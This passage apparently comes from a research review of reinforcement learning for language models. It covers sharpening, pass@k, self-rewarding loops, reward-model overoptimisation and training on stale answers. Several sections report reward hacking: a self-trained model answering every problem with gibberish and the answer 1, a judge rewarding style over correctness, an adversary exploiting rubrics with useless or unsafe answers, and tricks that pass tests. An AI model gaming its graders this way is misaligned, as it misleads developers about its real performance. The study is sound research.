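A model can benefit from narrowing even without an outside grader. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why some models improve when they train on their own judgements, even though self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. They argue that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer, but finding its most probable answer may require searching an enormous number of sequences. Training can do that search in advance, a process they call sharpening, so that the model gives the answer directly.

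In the simplest form of self-reward, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the original model. Researchers tested this by drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at each step. They also proved that fine-tuning on such selected answers works if the original model gives good answers enough probability. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can relax that condition.

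Whether sharpening helps depends on whether the model's most likely answer is right. One way to sharpen a distribution is to raise every probability to a power and rescale. With a power of four, A in the three-answer example rises from 0.5 to 0.87 and B falls from 0.3 to 0.11. The same operation would help on a question where the right answer started out as the most likely.

If sharpening accounted for most of the gains from reinforcement learning, the grader would hardly matter. The best evidence for this view is from Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sampled from a sharpened version of a base model, without training or a grader, and roughly matched a leading reinforcement-learning method on single attempts. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, later found that such samplers do not reach the sharpened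 distribution with realistic amounts of compute. A simpler search for probable answers recovered most of the gains. When they trained models to match the sharpened distribution closely, the improvements were erratic and depended on the model.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used the same reinforcement-learning procedure to compare a reward for correct answers with sharpening, which rewards answers the model already gives high probability. With sharpening, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%. With the reward for correct answers, accuracy rose to 66.9% and stayed there. Sharpening lowered accuracy because every extra token makes an answer less probable, so the most probable answers tend to be very short. When the researchers removed this advantage, accuracy ended at 60.0%. On harder contest problems,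 a 4-billion-parameter model trained for correctness beat every form of sharpening they tried. A correct grader therefore contributes something beyond the model's own confidence.

### The dispute over pass@k

Whether that contribution includes new abilities became a major dispute in 2025. Researchers approached it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

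$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k measures whether the model can reach a right answer at all. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. If training lowers the 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 falls by only 0.9 percentage points, but pass@256 drops to 23%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when the number of attempts per problem, $k$, was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$.

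A model with enough attempts will guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions easier to find and added no new ones. Models trained on a stronger teacher's answers did learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before. On this evidence, an offline pipeline could teach a model something that an online loop could not.

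The best-known reply, ProRL (2025), used much longer training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the replies as finding that extended training could widen a model's reach on unfamiliar tasks and that it produced new strategies on some extremely hard ones. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The two camps had mostly tested different kinds of problem. Yue and colleagues concentrated on familiar mathematics and code, where base models already did well.

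### What the 2026 experiments settled

A fall in pass@k at large $k$ can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had solved, so the total fell. Some of these changes are due to luck, since a model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

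The more convincing evidence comes from an experiment that changed which problems the model trained on. The usual method samples eight answers per problem. If even one is right, the model's success rate is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can't expand what the model can solve, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. The researchers therefore updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. These updates had no right answers to reinforce, so they worked entirely by making wrong answers less likely.

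Longer training also reduced the share of problems the model could solve within many attempts, while barely improving its accuracy on a single attempt. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar explanation through different experiments. They trained small image classifiers on data in which some classes were rare, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the rare classes at first widened what a classifier could get right, but prolonged training made it forget the common classes. They found the same trade-off between hard and easy problems in language models. This trade-off explains why long training could help on unfamiliar tasks, where a model has little to forget, and appear useless on familiar ones.

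So reinforcement learning can add abilities, but a model trained with the standard recipe can lose more than it gains. The net effect on much larger models is less clear, because Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. Studies of models' internals have not settled what the training changes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training altered the output distribution but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and became active by the end. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the model's computation.

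### Online counterparts of real data

Offline, developers limit collapse by keeping old data and adding new data from outside. In an online loop, the closest equivalent to new outside data is a new prompt with a reliable grader. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and none if the result was certain in advance. In Chen and colleagues' run, problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight, by which point the model could learn little more from most of the prompts.

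Problems can also be too hard for a model to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail in 85% of cases, and under standard GRPO the model learns nothing from such a group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that these problems mark the limit of a model's ability and that a curriculum can move that limit. Drawing more answers also helps, since 256 attempts all fail only 8% of the time. This resembles the offline remedy of using a larger sample, but it works only if the grader recognises the right answer.

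A KL penalty does the job of old data by holding the policy near its starting point. Dymetman gives the policy that best balances reward against a penalty of weight $\beta$, where $a(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$:

$$p(y) \propto a(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a rewarded answer grow by a factor of *e* in total. In the three-answer example, B would rise to 0.54 under the correct grader, or fall to 0.16 under a grader that always rewarded A, before stopping. The penalty limits the benefit from a good grader and the damage from a bad one to the same factor. Developers can let the model move further by resetting the reference point. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, researchers did this when progress stalled or scores dropped, and the model began improving again.

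A weak penalty offers less protection than the formula suggests, because a real model may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies, one that gives right answers 93% of the time and keeps their original proportions, and another that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective. In practice, Cui and colleagues found that an ordinary KL penalty did not solve entropy collapse, whereas *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented training from breaking down.

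Entropy bonuses, which reward the policy for staying uncertain regardless of its answers, have no close offline counterpart. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that plain bonuses need careful targeting because a language model chooses from a vast number of tokens at each step of a long answer. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only postpones the collapse.

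Hwang and Hwang proved a more basic limit, which is that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. In the three-answer example, uniform exploration could keep B from disappearing, but A would stay more probable than B for as long as the grader rewarded A. When Hwang and Hwang gave rare answers a bonus in a majority-vote loop, more correct answers survived among the samples, but accuracy on a single attempt fell.

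## Does checking the data still protect a loop that is graded after every update?

Checking still protects an online loop, but a check that is good enough to clean a stored dataset can fail as a reward. A developer filters a fixed set of answers once, whereas a reward acts after every update on a policy that earlier rewards have already changed. The policy can therefore learn to exploit any mistake the grader makes consistently. Some graders also change during training, and one that changes with the policy can stop measuring performance on the task at all.

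### How good a filter has to be

Offline, an imperfect filter can be enough. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) starts with a small transformer that computes the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task in which a program can measure the error of every answer. When the model took the most probable token at each step, it came within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of the matrices. Beam search produced 50 candidates per matrix, and at least one was that close for 60.4% of the matrices. Choosing the candidate with the highest model probability did not help, since it was close enough only 19.2% of the time.

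They then worked out how good the selection has to be, using a simple classifier that learns from yes-or-no labels. A share $p$ of the labels is wrong. The filter keeps a correct label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$, which leaves $(1-p)\phi$ correct labels for every $p\psi$ wrong ones. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the true rule if the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, and the exact opposite if they don't. So training succeeds when

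$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Without a filter, $\psi = \phi$ and training fails once half the labels are wrong. Even a weak filter that keeps 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones raises that limit to two thirds, and a perfect filter raises it to 1.

The two rates, $\phi$ and $\psi$, depend on which model wrote the answers being filtered. Feng and colleagues found that when Llama-2 wrote news summaries, selecting among them with the stronger Llama-3 gave worse results than selecting with Llama-2 itself. Offline, a developer can measure $\phi$ and $\psi$ on a sample of the stored answers and rely on them, because the answers will not change.

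### The information argument

Why does the selection have to come from outside the model? Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, answer with the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a set of observations can add information about their source. Let $X$ be the task and $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ measures how much someone could learn about the task by studying the model. If each model learns only from the output of the previous one, then

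$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

An outside signal $S$ changes the limit to

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information that the signal adds to what the model already contains. A test suite or an answer key can keep it above zero, but the current model's grades of its own work can't, because they come from $Z_t$.

The inequality limits information, which is different from accuracy. A model may contain information that it doesn't use in its first answer, and sharpening can help the model use it, so a closed loop can improve for a while without violating the inequality. The second formula is also only an upper bound, so an informative grader makes lasting improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

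Li and colleagues argue that a grader's stability matters more than whether it applies a strict rule. In one of their projects, a judge model inferred from a conversation what a good reply should contain and then decided whether the reply met that standard. They repeatedly trained the judge on its own earlier judgements while keeping the replies the same. It accepted fewer replies each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although each critique looked reasonable on its own.

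Random noise did much less damage. In another test, a judge scored 1,000 answers 16 times each, and for only 24% of them did it give the same verdict on every criterion all 16 times. A model trained on that judge's scores still improved on unfamiliar tasks. Random errors largely cancel over many updates, while consistent errors add up. One judge made consistent errors because the correct solutions in its training set came from one family of models and the incorrect ones from another, so it learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics, but its accuracy on a balanced test did not improve.

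### From a filter to a target

A simple offline filter generates $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 answers this is about 1.8 nats. Suppose the model learns to write answers as good as its best of 16, and the developer repeats the selection on the new model. The second round picks the best of 16 answers that are each the best of 16, so the result is the best of 256, at a distance of 4.5 nats. After ten rounds, each answer is the best of 16^10, or about a trillion, and the distance is 26.7 nats. (Real models learn each selection imperfectly, so they move less.) Nobody could generate and filter a trillion answers per prompt, but a training run can move in that direction in small steps. If one answer in a billion has a flaw that the grader scores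 very highly, a pool of 16 will almost never contain it, but ten rounds of selection would make it common.

A pass-or-fail test works differently, because applying it to the same answers a second time removes no more of them. If a quarter of the answers pass, keeping only those moves the distribution by ln 4, or 1.4 nats, and a policy that kept them in their original proportions would move no further. But every mixture of passing answers earns full reward, so the policy can drift from those proportions without losing any. On a hard problem, the model might find the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and a trick that gets a wrong answer past the test once in 100. The trick is then rewarded ten times as often as the right answer. Since the same weights handle all problems, the policy may start using the trick on problems it could have solved.

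The offline theory treats $\psi$, the share of mistakes that pass the test, as constant. In an online loop, $\psi$ starts at its value for ordinary mistakes and rises towards 1, because training removes the mistakes that fail and a growing share of the rest are ones that pass. A developer who measured the filter on the starting model's answers would overestimate how well it works later in the run.

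### How much optimisation a learned grader can take

Many tasks have no test suite, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises against such a model for too long. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the truth.

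The true score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the early gain and how quickly it erodes. For best-of-$n$, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000, about 10 nats.

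More comparisons and larger reward models made the decline in the true score less severe. A KL penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. Surprisingly, the larger of two policies did not overoptimise sooner.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. When they compared them by the small reward model's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score. A long run that ends many nats from its starting point is therefore not worse than a filter for that reason by itself.

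Overoptimisation also occurs outside online loops. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, which don't train a separate reward model.

The 2022 curves left open how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$ nats, the true gain is at most

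$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Part of the reasoning is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $m$ answers is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons can't support any further gain.

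Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, the limit would be 13.3 nats, and doubling the data would add only 0.7. When a 70-billion-parameter model served as the ground truth, the simplified law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They tested the law on best-of-$n$ and on a method that reweights samples, so its fit to long reinforcement-learning runs is still uncertain. It also doesn't apply to proof checkers, which don't learn their rule from a limited set of comparisons.

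### When the policy grades itself

A reward model at least stays fixed while the policy learns to exploit it, whereas a self-rewarding model changes its own judge as it trains. Chen and colleagues call the typical failure a self-confirming loop. The writer and the judge share weights, so they share mistakes, and a reward tied to confidence favours the mistakes the model is most confident in.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple version in a fully online loop. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems. The most common final answer to each problem became its pseudo-label, which training treated as correct in place of the true answer. Solutions that matched the pseudo-label earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

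On each of three training sets, the model's accuracy on held-out contest problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. With MATH and past AIME problems, it matched a model trained on the true answers. With the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, accuracy initially rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, well before the end of the first pass through the data.

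The training reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped when accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the same final answer, 1. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well with the grader without doing the intended task. Always giving the same answer is an optimal policy under this reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 was active throughout but didn't prevent the collapse. The incoherent text had very high entropy, so a monitor that checks only for falling entropy could have missed the problem.

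Shafayat and colleagues then repeated the training on DAPO, this time using stored majority votes from the original model as labels for the whole run. The policy still learned from new answers it wrote at every step, but the grader no longer changed. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that of the self-rewarded model.

The stored labels came from the weaker starting model, so greater accuracy is unlikely to explain the stability. Freezing the labels removed the easy way to exploit the reward, because a policy that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only on problems where the original model's majority answer was 1. The result also fits the information argument. Labels from the starting model can't add knowledge of the task that the model lacked, but they do preserve the knowledge it had, much as old data does in an offline pipeline. They also preserve its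 mistakes, and a policy that trained on them long enough would learn those as well.

Two remedies besides freezing the labels worked. One was to keep the changing majority vote but train only on the easiest third of DAPO, and the model did not collapse in three passes. Its answers to these problems soon agreed about 90% of the time, which left little for it to learn and perhaps little pressure to game the reward. It reached roughly the accuracy of a model trained on true answers to the full set. Developers can choose the easy problems without an answer key by keeping those on which the original model's answers agree most often. The other remedy was early stopping. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, and holding out 1% of DAPO with its true answers was enough to find that step.

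The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base and again saw a collapse on the full DAPO set. They say it is an open question how far earlier findings on model collapse apply to their setting, since reinforcement learning does not fine-tune directly on generated text. This collapse differs from the loss of rare cases in a copying loop, because the model found a strategy that earned more reward than solving the problems.

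### Slower graders, second views and exploration

If a grader that follows the policy immediately is dangerous, slowing it down may help. In one method, *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the labels from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the policy's. With an averaging weight of 0.99, for example, the teacher would need 69 updates to absorb half of a sudden change in the policy. In a second method, the model answers each question and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to one version becomes the label for the other. A third method combines the two.

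All three trained stably. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored as follows on MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC, another set of contest problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 |
| Current policy's majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 |
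| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, however, all three methods scored slightly below the ordinary majority vote. None of them removes the incentive to cheat, because a policy that gave the same answer to every question would still give matching answers to rephrased questions, and the slow teacher would eventually give that answer too. The methods make that policy harder to reach, and the model didn't reach it in these runs.

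Exploration is another possible defence, and Hwang and Hwang worked out how much of it a self-graded loop needs. In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength $c$ pulls the policy towards giving all $n$ possible answers equally often. There are three regimes:

- If $c$ is below $1/n$, one answer always comes to dominate.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the policy always ends up giving every answer equally often.
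- Between the two values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Suppose one answer leads with a share $M$ below one half and the others are equally common. In the middle regime, $c$ must exceed $\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$ to keep the leader from taking over. This threshold is 0.18 when the leader has 20% of the probability and 0.27 when it has 40%, so the least exploration is needed early in training, when the leader's share is still small.

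These thresholds depend on details of the algorithm. A bonus for rare answers has to be two to three times larger if the software adds it after GRPO divides by the standard deviation rather than before. This may explain why a setting that works in one system fails in another. At best, though, exploration keeps a right answer among the model's samples, so that a better grader can reward it later.

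### Is a weak grader or a moving one to blame?

Chen and colleagues put graders in order of reliability:

1. Proof checkers accept only valid proofs, so a loop can run against them indefinitely without accepting a false one.
2. Tests and other kinds of execution are reliable but incomplete, because a wrong program can pass.
3. Reward models and AI judges can be no better than their own competence, and policies learn to exploit them.
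4. Self-assessment, such as a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, is the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Across the papers in the survey, loops with graders nearer the top of the ranking improved more, though the survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern can't show whether accuracy or stability matters, because proof checkers are both accurate and fixed, while self-assessment is both unreliable and constantly changing. A clean test would train the same policy with graders of several accuracies, each in a fixed version and a version that changes during training. The frozen-label experiment provides one such pair, and in that experiment the changes in the grader caused the harm.

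A fixed grader can still be too weak to help. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five offline rounds, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 selected programs per round. They compared training with no filter, with fixed filters that checked whether a program compiled or whether it was long and varied enough, and with self-review, in which the model scored its own programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, with the best filter of each kind.

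| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse under every filter. In the clearest case of self-review, the model's scores for its own code rose while the code got worse. Song and colleagues prove that a reviewer who gives every program the same score has no effect on training. They conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but self-review beat the fixed filters for three of the four models on this benchmark, and the two were level on another benchmark. The fixed filters checked very little. By the fifth round, about nine in ten of the Qwen model's programs compiled, so the filter discarded few, and a program can compile while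 doing the wrong thing. The frozen majority votes were also imperfect, but they gave some evidence of whether an answer was right.

Some graders work better when they are updated during the run. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of periodically collecting new human judgements and training a new reward model on them. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, dividing the run among $k$ reward models adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the true score. In effect, each new reward model lets the true score rise again by the same amount. The calculation can hold only up to some value of $k$, and they did not test it.

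Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, did test a grader that changes during training. Their loop writes its own medical tasks, each with a rubric, which is a weighted list of what an answer should and shouldn't contain. Before the policy trains on a task, a frozen model acts as an adversary. It reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the adversarial one by at least 0.20, the system revises the rubric with criteria that favour the honest answer, in at most two rounds.

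Nearly 99% of the original rubrics failed this test. Repairs reduced the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01 but rarely made a rubric safe. After the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. A third of all exploits contained false or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised.

Even so, the repaired rubrics were much better to train on. On HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks with rubrics written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 42.4 after training in a basic loop with no repairs. It scored 50.6 when the tasks and rubrics adapted to feedback from training, and 53.3 when the adversary was added, so most of the gain came from the adaptation. The total gain was almost as large, 10.3 points, when a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model did all the writing, attacking and judging. The gain fell to 4.0 points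 without access to medical references, which is consistent with part of the benefit coming from outside information.

The source of a grader's changes therefore seems to matter more than whether it changes. The majority vote shifted towards the policy's existing answers, while the rubrics changed to close loopholes.

| Grader | What changes it during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy's majority vote (Shafayat and colleagues) | The policy's own answers | Large gain, then collapse on DAPO |
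| Original model's majority vote (Shafayat and colleagues) | Nothing | Similar gain, stable |
| Slow teacher's majority vote (Zhang and colleagues) | The policy's answers, after a delay | Stable in the runs tested |
| Compilation check (Song and colleagues) | Nothing | Decline |
| Learned reward model (Gao and colleagues) | Nothing | Gain, then decline |
| Repaired rubrics (Dai and colleagues) | Training feedback and discovered exploits | Larger gain than without repairs |

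## What does faster feedback gain, and how little time does it leave to react?

Refreshing the model that writes the training answers gives much better results than training on a fixed dataset, and refreshing it every ten or even every hundred updates can bring nearly all of the gain. But a fast loop leaves less time to react. A small model can learn to exploit a flaw in its grader in little more than an hour, and training may advance by dozens of updates during an hour-long test of a checkpoint.

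### From offline to online by degrees

The synchronisation interval determines where training falls between the two kinds. Lanchantin and colleagues tried several intervals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained separate models for two tasks. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the stored one. For the other task, answering requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, a learned reward model supplied the scores. For comparison, they trained a fully online model on each task with GRPO.

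The AlpacaEval column shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, with a correction for length.

| Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| No refresh (offline) | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 35.1 | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 31.4 | 81.6 |
| 5 | Not run | Not run | 78.7 |
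| 1 (fully online) | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 |
| 1, with GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 75.2 |

On MATH-500, offline training gained 6.3 points, fully online DPO gained 11.3, and training with a refresh interval of 100 gained 11.5. The refreshed models' scores are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of more than a point. On AlpacaEval, a refresh interval of 10 kept 97% of the fully online gain.

The chat results also show where a longer interval between refreshes starts to do harm. An interval of 100 was too unstable with the settings the researchers used. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, which the model got through in 32 updates, so it would have seen every prompt about three times between refreshes. When GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard, a second chat benchmark, the offline model scored 38.2, the interval-10 model 43.0, the interval-5 model 49.8 and the fully online model 50.4. On those scores,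 an interval of 10 kept only about 40% of the fully online model's advantage over the offline one. With an older GPT-4 judge, the same interval-10 model scored within two points of the online one, so the drop may come from the judge.

These results all come from one small starting model, and the chat runs lasted only 1,500 updates. Slower refreshing did not prevent entropy collapse, which occurred in every maths run except the offline one. That exception is doubtful because the researchers measured entropy on the stored answers, which the model being trained had not written.

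In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that training on fresh answers helped even without extra human information. Their online models learned from a preference model trained on the same human comparisons that the offline models used directly. The online models still performed better on four tasks at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and they reached a higher peak, though both kinds of training eventually overoptimised and got worse. Neither wider coverage nor better answers in the fixed dataset convincingly explained the gap. Offline training did improve when the dataset's answers were close to those the starting model would write. The offline models also became better at telling good stored answers from bad ones while writing worse answers themselves.

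Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a model mainly needs feedback on the mistakes it is making now. If those mistakes take dozens of updates to change, refreshing the feedback every dozen or so updates is enough.

### Training on stale answers

Some answers are many times longer than others, so a system that waits for the longest one in each batch leaves expensive processors idle. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by generating answers and training at the same time, but some answers are then out of date when the model learns from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this lag into updates made while the model is still writing an answer and updates made while the finished answer waits to be used in training. Allowing older answers into training slowed early learning. Controlling the lag improved results on six mathematics benchmarks and preserved the time savings.

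*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of answers. After 1,600 updates, accuracy was lower with 16 updates per batch than with 4 for all three algorithms tested. Even with 16, 80% to 95% of the tokens passed a test for whether the current model might still have written them. Most of an answer from an earlier version of the model is therefore still usable, and the loss of accuracy may come from a small part of it.

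*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) identifies that part. GRPO's correction for older weights normally limits the effect of any token whose new probability is less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 times its old one. With stale answers, many useful tokens fall outside that range. Widening it to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning but also let in the updates that cause collapse. In these updates, the token comes from a below-average answer, and the current model already gives the token a much lower probability than the old model did. If the probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.03, for example, the model has mostly stopped making that mistake, but the stale answer keeps pushing the probability down.

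Corrections can recover most of the loss. *GAC* (2026), a method that controls how closely successive gradients align, brought Qwen3-8B to an average of 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks with a lag of 16 updates, compared with 53.8% with no lag. Other methods designed for stale data scored four to five points lower, and plain GRPO collapsed completely at a lag of 32. *Stale but Stable* (2026) adjusts the permitted range to each answer's age. In *BAPO* (2025), entropy fell faster and training became less stable as the lag grew.

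### When a long interval becomes unsafe

An interval counts updates, but the danger depends on how far the model moves during them. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the gap between the model in training and the copy that generates answers as

$$\theta_t - \phi_t = \eta \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1} u_j$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current weights, $\phi_t$ is the weights of the generating copy, and $k$ is the number of updates since the last refresh. The learning rate $\eta$ scales each update $u_j$. If the updates are bounded, the gap between $\theta_t$ and $\phi_t$ at the end of an interval of $S$ updates is at most proportional to $S\eta$. Doubling the interval should then halve the highest safe learning rate.

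The researchers tested this on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using plain GRPO without corrections for staleness. They counted a sudden, severe drop in reward as a collapse. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the number of updates before collapse.

| Learning rate | Interval 8 | Interval 16 | Interval 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
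| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less stayed stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Regardless of the interval, the collapses came when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the learning rate can therefore prevent a collapse or only double the time before it happens. Scores on both training and test problems can rise before a collapse, so a long period of improvement doesn't prove that the settings are safe.

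The obvious warning sign, how closely each gradient's direction matches the previous one's, also gives little notice. In the researchers' runs close to the stability boundary, this measure settled at the level of a healthy run and rose only around the time the reward fell.

The numbers in the table are neat partly because the researchers could time a collapse only by the refresh at which it appeared. With an interval of 32 and the highest learning rate, the first refreshed copy had already failed. The researchers ran most settings only once, although three repeats at interval 32 gave the same times. Qwen3-8B, tested at interval 16, lasted twice as long as the Llama models at each learning rate that led to collapse.

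Failures at intervals of 8 to 32 don't contradict the success of DPO at 100, because the two sets of experiments used different algorithms and training settings, and DPO doesn't require the current model to have written the answers. We therefore can't infer a safe interval for one system from results on another.

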